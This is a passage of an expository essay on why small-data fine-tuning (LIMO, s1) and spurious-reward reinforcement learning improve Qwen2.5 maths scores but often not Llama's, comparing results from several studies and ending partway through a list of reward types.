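# Why small-data fine-tuning works on Qwen2.5 and often fails on Llama

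## What is a less-is-more result, and how are these models trained?

A less-is-more result is a large gain on some task after fine-tuning a language model on very little data or under very weak supervision. Fine-tuning is further training of a model already trained on a large body of text. In 2025 several groups reported such results in mathematics. Test scores seemed to rise sharply after training on a few hundred worked solutions, on a single problem, or even with rewards unrelated to the right answer. Most of this work used Qwen2.5, Alibaba's model family. On Llama, Meta's model family, the same methods often achieved much less, and some made the model worse.

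In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using rewards given at random, whether or not the answer was right. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards brought no comparable gain on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models are not fully comparable, because Meta had already tuned that Llama model to follow instructions and the Qwen model had no such tuning. But Shao and colleagues also trained the plain Llama-3.1-8B, and they report that spurious rewards (rewards with little or no correct information) nearly always failed outside the Qwen family.

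Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty reward checks, lists three rival explanations: a quirk of the training algorithm that amplifies habits the model already had, leaked test problems, and the strength of the model. All three depend on what the model had learned before fine-tuning, so the order of training matters.

### The stages of training

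Developers train a language model in stages. A single school problem can show how the stages differ. The problem is to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), which is 3√13.

In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code. The text about distances might include a textbook page that derives the formula, a forum thread in which a student gets it wrong, or a few lines of Python that compute a distance. Nothing marks one passage as a question and another as its answer.

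Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller and far more selective body of text, typically billions of tokens. The term has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which used mid-training to change how Llama responds to later training, places it between pre-training and post-training in how much data and computing it needs. For example, the paper's largest dataset has 73.8 billion tokens of filtered mathematical web pages. It also used 5.9 billion tokens of questions with short worked answers, about 1 billion of questions with long answers in which the solver may reflect and backtrack, and about 0.8 billion of ordinary instructions and replies. At this stage, the distance problem might appear as an explicit question with its solution directly underneath.

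Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) presents a problem with a complete solution and trains the model to reproduce that solution token by token. The example defines what counts as a good answer, including its layout and length. Developers normally use many examples. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a figure of more than a million for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, so a strong result from a thousand is surprising.

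In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model gets the problem but not the solution. It writes its own answers, and a program compares each final answer with the known one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program ignores the reasoning. Most of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one only relative to the others in its group (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025). Suppose the model writes 16 answers to the distance problem and 4 of them reach 3√13. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. A rule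 called clipping limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in one update.

If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So at any one step of RLVR, the model learns only from questions it answers correctly some but not all of the time. For the reinforcement learning of Alibaba's instruction-tuned maths models, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, kept only problems on which between 2 and 5 of 8 sampled answers were correct. They judged that a model with fewer than 2 correct answers lacked the basic capability to learn from the problem.

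A base model is the model that a study fine-tunes. It has usually had no SFT or RLVR, but some studies start from an instruction-tuned model, and this difference can matter a good deal when we compare two model families.

### The models, and what their makers disclose

Qwen2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each in a pre-trained and an instruction-tuned version. Alibaba pre-trained it on 18 trillion tokens, up from 7 trillion for its predecessor, Qwen2. The Qwen Team is fairly open about the kinds of mathematical text it used. It added the training data of its two specialist lines, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder, to the general mixture. It also used older models, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, to generate synthetic text on mathematics, code and other subjects, and filtered the output with reward models (models that grade text). It reduced the share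 of shopping, entertainment and social-media pages and increased that of science and technology. According to the *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), the coding corpus contains the Qwen2.5-Math pre-training corpus.

This makes the general-purpose Qwen2.5 a poor control for the maths version, so a method's success on both is closer to one piece of evidence than two. Shao and colleagues group Qwen2.5 with Llama and OLMo among families "not specifically optimized for mathematical reasoning during pretraining", which is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's own account.

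Qwen2.5-Math comes in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. It starts from the weights of Qwen2.5 and continues pre-training on more than a trillion further tokens of mathematics, which is a form of mid-training on an unusually large scale. Yang and colleagues say the data includes web text, code snippets, encyclopedias, exam questions and synthetic question-and-answer pairs, some refined from pairs in existing documents and others generated by a Qwen2 model. The instruction-tuned versions then went through SFT on problems from the training sets of MATH and of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For about 395,000 problems, the SFT data includes solutions that call a Python interpreter.

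The Qwen2.5-Math-7B that gained 21.4 points had not been through this SFT. However, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, which wrote some of the synthetic pre-training text, had been fine-tuned in much the same way, so it is quite possible that this text included close relatives of MATH problems. Outsiders can't work out how many, if any, because Alibaba released the models' weights but not their training text. The description of the maths corpus doesn't break it down by source, and the description of the 18 trillion tokens doesn't give the share that was mathematics. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *Spurious Rewards*, wrote in a May 2025 Interconnects newsletter post, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, that much of what people suspect about these models is hard to confirm, which makes them "messier to do science on".

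Llama 3.1 and 3.2 are the usual comparison, mostly at 8 and 3 billion parameters. The amount of mathematics in pre-training seems a weak explanation on its own for the difference between Qwen and Llama. The only figure in circulation for Llama 3 is 3.7 trillion tokens of mathematical reasoning text, which *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study of small-data fine-tuning, cites from Meta's own report. That is more than three times the minimum size that Alibaba's engineers give for the Qwen2.5-Math corpus. The ratio may mislead, because the two companies need not count the same things as mathematics, and Qwen2.5-Math also inherits whatever mathematics its 18 trillion general tokens contained. The kind of text seems a more promising explanation, in particular how much of it took the form of problems with worked solutions, but there is little information about this. Wang and colleagues,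 who compared the two families directly, suspect that the cause lies in pre-training and describe its details as opaque.

OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the exception because its training data are open. Shao and colleagues included it partly because they hoped later researchers could trace the presence or absence of a behaviour back to those data.

The models also start from very different places. These are the MATH-500 scores that Shao and colleagues measured before any reinforcement learning of their own:

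| Model | Tuning before the study | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | none beyond pre-training and further maths text | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | none beyond pre-training and further maths text | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none beyond pre-training | 41.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 36.8% |
| OLMo2-7B | none beyond pre-training | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | SFT | 21.4% |

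OLMo2-7B had far more room to improve than Qwen, but its scores stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards. Room for improvement therefore evidently doesn't explain why Qwen behaves differently.

### The tests

MATH-500 is a subset of MATH, a 2021 collection of competition problems with short, checkable answers. Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so the gain of 21.4 points means 107 more problems solved, which is far too many to be due to luck. The test's weakness is that its problems had been public for years before Alibaba trained Qwen2.5.

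The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are contests for school students, and the best students advance to a harder round, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each year's AIME has 30 problems, and researchers treat the 2024 and 2025 exams as separate tests. The 2025 problems postdate the knowledge cutoff of every model that Shao and colleagues tested, so those models cannot have memorised them.

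Thirty problems make a noisy test, though. Each is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true accuracy is 20% and it answers each problem once, the standard error of its score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or about 7 points; on 500 problems it would be just under 2. Averaging over many attempts at each problem reduces the randomness of individual attempts, but a few problems that happen to suit a model can still change its score a lot. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, or about three problems. On AIME 2025, the changes from every reward other than the true one lay between −0.4 and +4.5 points, so the largest gain was worth little more than one problem. A gain of that size is compatible with a small real improvement or none.

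Scores also depend on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Average@8, which Shao and colleagues use for AMC, is the mean accuracy over eight sampled answers to each problem, and so a steadier estimate of the same thing. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt,

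pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, pass@1 is 5% and pass@64 is about 96%. Training that moves p from 0.05 to 0.5 on such a problem raises pass@1 from 5% to 50%, although the model could already solve the problem about once in twenty attempts. A gain in pass@1 therefore isn't enough by itself to tell whether training elicited an ability the model already had or conferred one it lacked.

### From LIMA to LIMO

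*LIMA*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), introduced the phrase "less is more" to this literature, and it used a Llama model. The team trained Meta's original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA using SFT on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, varying the questions but keeping the style of the answers uniform. Crowd workers then compared the model's replies with those of other systems on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's reply equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA's replies to those of a model trained on 52,000 examples. This second comparison is perhaps more telling, because both models started from the same LLaMA.

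Zhou and colleagues inferred from this what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining". On this view, alignment (here, training a model to be a helpful assistant) teaches the model to choose among formats and styles it could already produce. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. Their follow-up tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fit the hypothesis. More varied prompts and better answers improved the model's replies, but more examples of the same sort did little.

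The evidence is good for style and much weaker for capabilities. Crowd workers chose the reply they liked better on prompts such as planning a trip or giving advice to a parent, and the comparison didn't require a long chain of correct steps. The hypothesis is also vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that it doesn't precisely define "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters can cite quite different findings in its favour (few examples, few changed parameters, a well-chosen prompt) and critics can use the same vagueness to attack it.

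Two years after LIMA, Ye and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics. Based on an experiment with 817 worked solutions, they proposed the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, or LIMO hypothesis. The hypothesis is that when pre-training has "comprehensively encoded" the knowledge of a domain in a foundation model (a large general-purpose pre-trained model), "sophisticated reasoning capabilities can emerge through minimal but precisely orchestrated demonstrations of cognitive processes".

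The hypothesis is that the number of examples needed does not depend on how hard the task is, provided two conditions hold. The model must already have the prerequisite knowledge in its parameters, and the demonstrations must break hard problems into explicit steps that a reader can follow. Ye and colleagues add that the model needs room to write a long solution in order to apply its knowledge. LIMA's task did not require this.

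The hypothesis covers foundation models in general and doesn't mention Qwen. The paper also suggests that any reasoning capability, however complex, might be activated this way, and it uses Llama 3, with its 3.7 trillion mathematical tokens, as an example of how much mathematics modern pre-training contains. By that standard, Llama 3 should meet the first condition, and a few hundred well-made solutions should work on it too. If they don't, a defender can reply that Llama's knowledge was not "comprehensively" encoded after all. But the hypothesis includes no way to measure that in advance, so a defender could give the same reply after any failure.

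## Do small curated fine-tuning sets work on models other than Qwen2.5?

The best evidence for the LIMO hypothesis comes from a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. After training on about 800 worked solutions, it solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems, up from about one in six. The same data did far less for an older Qwen model, the smallest Qwen2.5 model the team tried, and two Llama models. But both Llama models were much smaller than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and we can't tell how much they gained without their scores before training, so these results don't show that small curated sets only work on Qwen2.5.

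### How the LIMO examples were chosen

LIMO has two versions, the first with 817 examples and the later one with 800. The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) released both datasets and a model trained on each. Both models start from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned.

For the later version, Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of mathematics problems from public datasets, AIME exams before 2024, the MATH collection, and Chinese school and university papers. They discarded every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved within four attempts. Then a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, tried each remaining problem 32 times. DeepSeek had made this model by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from a reasoning model. The team kept only the 2,125 problems that this model solved one to three times. They also checked the problems for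 runs of words shared with the test sets and found none.

Three models then wrote several solutions to each problem: DeepSeek-R1, which is DeepSeek's large reasoning model, the same distilled Qwen model, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen Team. Ye and colleagues read through the solutions, listed what seemed to make some of them better, and turned the list into a scoring formula:

- length, with a weight of 30%
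- words of checking, such as "check" and "verify", 20%
- tentative words, such as "perhaps" and "might", 25%
- connecting words, such as "therefore" and "since", 25%

The formula adjusts the word counts for solution length. The team took the highest-scoring solution to each problem and kept the best 800 problem-solution pairs. So in practice, the "precisely orchestrated demonstrations" in the LIMO hypothesis are long solutions to very hard problems, with many words associated with checking, doubt and inference.

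The training set has few examples, but the amount of training is not as small. A solution could run to about 16,000 tokens, and the model went through the whole set 15 times, so it processed 12,000 long solutions, counting repeats.

### Results on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct

In the first version, the 817 examples raised accuracy from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH-500. The later version reached 63.3% and 95.6%. The AIME difference between the versions is about two problems, which could easily be noise.

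Ye and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on two much larger datasets. OpenThoughts-114k has 114,000 problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. NuminaMath has competition problems with shorter step-by-step solutions, and the team took 100,000 of them at random. These are some of the results from the later version, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | LIMO (800) | OpenThoughts (114,000) | NuminaMath (100,000) |
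|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 6.5 |
| MATH-500 | 79.4 | 95.6 | 80.6 | 59.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 64.0 | 96.3 | 80.5 | 40.6 |
| 2024 Chinese high-school league | 27.3 | 84.2 | 74.1 | 11.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 48.0 | 70.7 | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| Average of all ten tests | 49.9 | 78.1 | 58.3 | 32.3 |

The gain is large and extends to more than one test, including recent Chinese league problems and GPQA, which isn't a mathematics test. But the 45.8% absolute improvement in the paper's abstract is the gap between LIMO and the NuminaMath model, which fine-tuning had made considerably worse. The average gain over the model before fine-tuning is 28.2 points.

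Ye and colleagues attribute the damage from NuminaMath to its uncurated solutions. Alibaba's instruction tuning may instead have already taught the model a better way of writing solutions, which 100,000 shorter ones partly overwrote. In either case, NuminaMath is a weak baseline. Comparing LIMO with OpenThoughts is a better test of curation, because both datasets contain long solutions by reasoning models. On AIME 2024, OpenThoughts raised the model's score by 33.7 points without LIMO's selection process, compared with 46.8 points for LIMO.

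Other measurements make the advantage of curation look even smaller. *Input-Time Scaling* (Huang and Guo, 2025), a preprint by two independent researchers, lists scores for several models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-32B. On AIME 2024, the LIMO model scored 56.7%, below the 68.0% for OpenThinker-32B, which was trained on 114,000 examples that appear to be the same OpenThoughts data. The preprint gives the LIMO model 86.6% on MATH-500, while Ye and colleagues reported 94.8% and 95.6% from their own tests. Differences in how researchers run a test can evidently shift a score by eight points or more, so small gaps between scores from different papers mean little.

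The same list includes s1, the other well-known small dataset. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,000 difficult and varied problems with long solutions, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on it. Huang and Guo report that the resulting model scores 36.0% on AIME 2024 and 84.8% on MATH-500. They report 64.7% and 89.0% for s1.1, a revised model also trained on 1,000 examples. If 16.5% is a fair starting point on AIME, the first model gained about 20 points and the revised one about 48. Both gains are large, but the choice of examples or solutions evidently makes a big difference. s1 adds no evidence about other models, because it uses the same base model as LIMO.

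Huang and Guo also tested curation more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct once on the LIMO data and once on 1,000 mathematics examples drawn at random from OpenThoughts, requiring only that each output contain a marked final answer. The model trained on LIMO scored 61.0% on AIME 2024, 40.0% on AIME 2025 and 92.0% on MATH-500, while the one trained on the random examples scored 63.7%, 50.0% and 94.8%. On this model, LIMO's selection process had no visible benefit over a random draw from a large pool of long solutions.

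Ye and colleagues' own experiments partly support this. They trained the model on each of three sets of 500 problems, ranging from the easiest levels of MATH to past AIME papers, all with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, which they describe as a 16% improvement from problem selection alone. If they mean 16 percentage points over the easiest set, then 500 easy problems with long solutions had already raised the model's score from 16.5% to about 35%. They also report that, for the same 500 problems, solutions that scored higher on their formula produced better models. But the formula weights length most heavily, so it is hard to tell whether the models improved simply because the solutions were longer.

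The amount of data needed is less clear. Ye and colleagues ranked their pool by solution quality and trained on the best 400 examples, the best 800, and so on up to 2,000. AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 57.5% with 400 examples to 63.3% with 800 and 69.6% with 2,000, while MATH-500 accuracy stayed between about 95% and 96%. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples, and adding more still helped a little.

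Huang and Guo found the opposite. Training on 15,000 OpenThoughts examples led to 46.7% on AIME 2024, well below the 63.7% from 1,000, and they conclude that adding data of the same kind does harm. Their training schedule suggests another explanation. They describe a fixed 240 updates of 48 examples each, or 11,520 examples in total. On that schedule, the model would see each of 1,000 examples about 11 times, but it wouldn't get through 15,000 even once. Repetition may be an important reason these small sets work, which the phrase "less is more" tends to obscure.

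### The test on an older Qwen model

The LIMO hypothesis is about pre-training, so Ye and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning a model with weaker pre-training, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the LIMO data. They describe this model as having the same architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct but worse pre-training data for math and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 60.4% on MATH-500 in the first version of the paper, and 9.2% and about 65% in the later version.

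In the later version of their paper, Ye and colleagues call the gap between the two models an improvement of 54.1 percentage points on AIME, but this is the difference between the models' final scores. To tell whether the examples helped one model more, we need to know how much each model gained, and their account of the comparison doesn't give Qwen1.5's scores before training.

This hardly matters for AIME. Accuracy can't be lower than zero, so Qwen1.5 can have gained at most 10.0 points in the first version, while Qwen2.5 gained 40.6. It matters a lot for MATH-500, where Qwen2.5 gained 15.4 points. If Qwen1.5 started below 45.0%, it gained more than Qwen2.5 did, and a start that low seems quite possible for an older chat model. The result could therefore mean that the examples do little for a model with weaker pre-training, or that they help it substantially on moderately difficult problems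 while AIME problems remain too hard for it.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training either. Both models had gone through instruction tuning, and nothing suggests that Alibaba tuned them in the same way. Some of what Ye and colleagues credit to better pre-training may come from the million-example SFT of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One could separate the effects of pre-training and instruction tuning by training the base versions of both models on the LIMO data and reporting all scores before and after.

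Still, the AIME result is evidence that a few hundred long solutions aren't enough on their own. Even after LIMO training, Qwen1.5 did worse on AIME than Qwen2.5 had before the same training. The result also shows that the contrast can't simply be between Qwen and everything else, because a large Qwen model didn't show the effect on AIME.

### The effect of size

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 800 examples. After training, the smallest scored 2.5% on AIME 2024 and the largest 68.3%. The 72-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion one by only one or two problems on AIME and scored slightly lower on MATH-500 (94.8% against 95.6%).

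All five models belong to one family and had similar training, so Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's 2.5% is a reason not to judge other families by their small models. If we didn't know its family, this model would look like a failure of the LIMO hypothesis. A defender of the hypothesis could again reply that the model encoded too little knowledge, but the same reply would apply to small models of any family.

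Fine-tuning made an even smaller Qwen model worse. In *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2025) trained the base Qwen2.5-1.5B model on 690 long solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to problems from MATH. Its MATH-500 accuracy fell from 23.8% to 18.4%, although it did pick up DeepSeek-R1's phrases, such as "Wait" and "Let me check". LIMO's scoring formula rewards such phrases, but a small model can learn to produce them without solving more problems.

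Differences other than size could also have contributed to this drop. Chen and colleagues used a model that had only been pre-trained, whereas Ye and colleagues used instruction-tuned ones. Chen and colleagues also went through their examples only twice, so the model processed 1,380 solutions in total, compared with 12,000 for LIMO. Their problems, from the MATH dataset, were easier too.

Other work suggests that model size matters. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that base models differ considerably in how much they gain from training on long solutions, and that models of up to 3 billion parameters don't benefit consistently and do better with shorter ones. If this is right, LIMO and s1 are poorly suited to small models of any family, and a fair test of Llama needs either a larger Llama or shorter solutions.

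### Tests on Llama

Huang and Guo trained Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on the LIMO data. They don't specify whether these were the base or instruction-tuned versions. In most of their experiments, they put a description of an invented character (a "persona") before each question to see whether irrelevant text helps or harms. The runs without personas are the closest to Ye and colleagues' experiment.

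In those runs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.5% on AIME 2024, 4.2% on AIME 2025 and 58.8% on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.5%, 0.8% and 33.0%. Each model answered every AIME problem four times, so 2.5% means three correct answers out of 120.

As with Qwen1.5, the AIME 2024 scores limit the possible gain. Neither Llama model can have gained more than 2.5 points, so LIMO had practically no effect on their performance on this test. But Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct also scored 2.5% after LIMO training. The AIME results therefore show no difference between the two families at 3 billion parameters, because the test is too hard for models of this size to reveal one.

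The Llama results on MATH-500 might even be a success. Shao and colleagues measured 36.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before any training of their own. If Huang and Guo used the same version and a comparable test, the LIMO data raised its accuracy by 22 points, more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gained on the same test. If they used the plain version, the starting point was probably lower and the gain larger. It isn't certain which version they used or whether the tests were comparable, since the two teams may have used different prompts and answer-length limits. Part of any gain could also come from learning to present the answer in a form that the grader accepts. Even so, these results don't prove that small curated sets fail on Llama, because they show a failure only on AIME, and the outcome on the easier MATH-500 is unclear.

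The choice of examples seems to have mattered more for Llama than for the large Qwen model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.8% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on LIMO, but 44.2% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random OpenThoughts examples. More generally, Huang and Guo observed that the curated set did as well or better on models of up to 8 billion parameters, while the random examples did better at 32 billion.

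Llama-3.2-3B scored just 1.6% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on the random examples, but this is probably a poor measure of its mathematical ability. When Huang and Guo used the same kind of data but placed a random persona before each training question, the model scored 39.6% on ordinary test questions. The irrelevant personas can't have taught it algebra, so the model that scored 1.6% probably often failed to finish its solutions or to state an answer that the grader could read.

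Huang and Guo report much better results from one set of runs, but these are poor evidence about Llama until someone repeats the experiment. After training on LIMO questions with relevant personas, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 71% and 74% on MATH-500 and between 10.8% and 15.0% on AIME 2024. But its score on GPQA fell to between 4% and 8%, from about 38% in the run without personas. This combination is odd for Llama and closely resembles the scores they report for another model in their study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They may have mixed up the two models' results, though that is only a guess.

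The preprint has other irregularities. According to the preprint, the 32-billion-parameter models answered each problem once, so every AIME score should be a multiple of 3.33%, but the score listed for LIMO is 61.0%. The scores listed for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B are also identical on all four tests before and after training on 1,000 OpenThoughts examples. The Llama scores without personas look plausible, but they deserve less confidence than a result that several teams have reproduced.

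The table below collects the main results. The Llama scores, the s1 scores and the two results marked "retrained" come from Huang and Guo. The Qwen2.5-1.5B result comes from Chen and colleagues, and the rest come from Ye and colleagues. A dash means the study's text gives no number.

| Base model | Training data | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
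| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | LIMO, 800 | – | 68.3 | – | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, 817 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, 800 | 16.5 | 63.3 | 79.4 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, retrained | – | 61.0 | – | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThoughts, 1,000 random, retrained | – | 63.7 | – | 94.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1, 1,000 | – | 36.0 | – | 84.8 |
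| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | LIMO, 817 | – | 10.0 | – | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | LIMO, 800 | – | 2.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 solutions, 690 | – | – | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LIMO | – | 2.5 | – | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenThoughts, 1,000 random | – | 4.2 | – | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | LIMO | – | 2.5 | – | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OpenThoughts, 1,000 random | – | 0.8 | – | 1.6 |

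Neither Ye and colleagues nor Huang and Guo compared the two families at a size where AIME could show a difference. The informative experiment would be to train a Llama model with about 70 billion parameters on the LIMO data and measure it before and after training, in the same way as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

A Llama model of that size can learn from long solutions when there are enough of them. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples, and Huang and Guo list it at 70.0% on AIME 2024 and 94.5% on MATH-500. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same number of examples scored 70.8% on AIME 2024. Llama needed more than twice as many parameters to match it, so this doesn't show that the families are equal, but it suggests that Llama's architecture and pre-training don't rule out this kind of reasoning. We don't know whether a few hundred examples would have been enough.

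A model about the size of Llama-3.1-8B can also do well on AIME. Huang and Guo fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the LIMO data, and it scored 64.2% on AIME 2024. However, the model had already had extensive training on reasoning solutions. Much of its ability presumably came from that training, and the 800 LIMO examples may have contributed only a little.

### Are the examples fitted to Qwen?

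Ye and colleagues used Qwen models in most of the steps that produced the LIMO data. They removed problems that one Qwen model solved easily, kept those that a second solved only rarely, and generated solutions with three models, two of which were Qwen models. So the problems are near the limit of what a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model can solve, and many of the solutions may resemble text that Qwen2.5-32B would produce. It is reasonable to infer that the dataset suits Qwen2.5 better than it suits Llama. Ye and colleagues didn't test this, and the OpenThoughts examples that Huang and Guo used don't help test it, because those solutions were generated with QwQ-32B, which is also a Qwen model.

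Chen and colleagues offer a way to make the idea of fit precise. They define the value of a training example, which they call its sample effect, as

V(a, s, θ) = g(θ) · ∇ ln π(a, s).

Here s is a problem, a is a solution, and π(a, s) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes that solution. The gradient ∇ ln π(a, s) is the direction in which training on the solution moves the parameters, and g(θ) is the direction that would raise accuracy on the test problems fastest. If the two directions agree, V is large and the example helps. V is zero when they are at right angles, and the example then doesn't improve test accuracy, even if it looks good to a human reader. Since both directions depend on θ, the same solution can help one model and be useless or harmful to another.

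The definition describes only the first small steps of training, when an update's effect can be treated as roughly linear, but it led Chen and colleagues to an experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with reinforcement learning until its accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at around 60%. They then sampled solutions from this trained model and used 500 of them for SFT on a fresh copy of the original. The fresh copy, which had no reinforcement learning itself, matched Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Fine-tuning the same base model on 690 solutions by the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 had reduced its accuracy.

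Shortness can't be the whole explanation for why the 500 solutions worked, at around 700 tokens. The step-by-step solutions that come with MATH are also short, and SFT on about 900 of them brought little or no immediate improvement. How close the solutions are to what the model would naturally write seems to matter as well. If so, data that fit Qwen would tend to work less well on Llama. The count of 500 also understates the supervision involved, because the solutions summarise a reinforcement-learning run with access to 11,000 problems and their answers.

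A medical comparison across model families gives the idea modest support. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, compared ways of choosing 1,000 examples from about 23,000 questions with long solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are similar in size and both instruction-tuned, so in this respect the comparison is better controlled than the LIMO tests. Their own selection method came first on both models. But S2L, an older method that groups examples by how a small model's errors on them change during training, came second on Llama and was barely better than random selection on Qwen.

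A selection method that works on one family may thus do little for the other. But the winning method beat the next best by only 1.1 percentage points at most on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. The pool also wasn't neutral, because its makers had removed every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer. The comparison ranks selection methods, so it doesn't establish whether Llama gained as much as Qwen from 1,000 examples. For mathematics, Jin and colleagues trained only Qwen.

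There is also some evidence against the idea that fit explains LIMO's success. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with three sets of 500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 wrote every solution, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct still reached 51.5% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-R1 isn't a Qwen model, so a large Qwen2.5 model doesn't need solutions written by other Qwen models. Perhaps a strong model can learn from almost any competent long solution, while a weaker one needs solutions closer to its own way of writing. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why curation made little difference to the large Qwen model and why DeepSeek-R1's solutions harmed the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

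For a direct test, researchers could build a second dataset by LIMO's method, using Llama models instead of Qwen models to judge difficulty and write solutions. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter Llama model could write the solutions. The researchers could then train a Qwen and a Llama model of similar size on each dataset. If each model did best with the data from its own family, the fit between data and model would explain part of the difference. If Qwen gained more from both datasets, the explanation would have to be what Qwen had learned before fine-tuning.

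## Do one-example and spurious rewards improve models other than Qwen2.5?

LIMO's examples may have suited Qwen2.5 because Qwen models helped to write them. Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem, since each model learns from its own answers. The model families also differ more clearly under reinforcement learning than with small curated sets. Shao and colleagues trained ten models with the same set of rewards. The Qwen2.5 models improved under most of them, while the Llama and OLMo models improved mainly when the reward carried information about the right answer. Two later studies report that some models outside the Qwen family also respond to random rewards. If they are right, the effect depends on what a particular model has learned, which its family only roughly predicts.

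### Five ways to reward an answer

Shao and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards* in June 2025, revised it in February 2026, and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They used GRPO throughout and changed only the reward. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 64 problems from DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems, for a total of about 307,000 answers over 300 steps. The amount of data is therefore not especially small, and these count as less-is-more results because the supervision is weak.

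The five rewards work as follows:

- **Ground truth:** an answer earns 1 if it matches the known correct answer, and 0 otherwise.
- **Majority vote:** before training, the model answers each problem 64 times. Its most common answer becomes the label, right or wrong, and matching answers earn 1.
- **Format:** an answer earns 1 if it contains a non-empty box (the LaTeX command that mathematicians use to mark a final result), whatever is in the box.
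- **Random:** a coin flip decides between 1 and 0.
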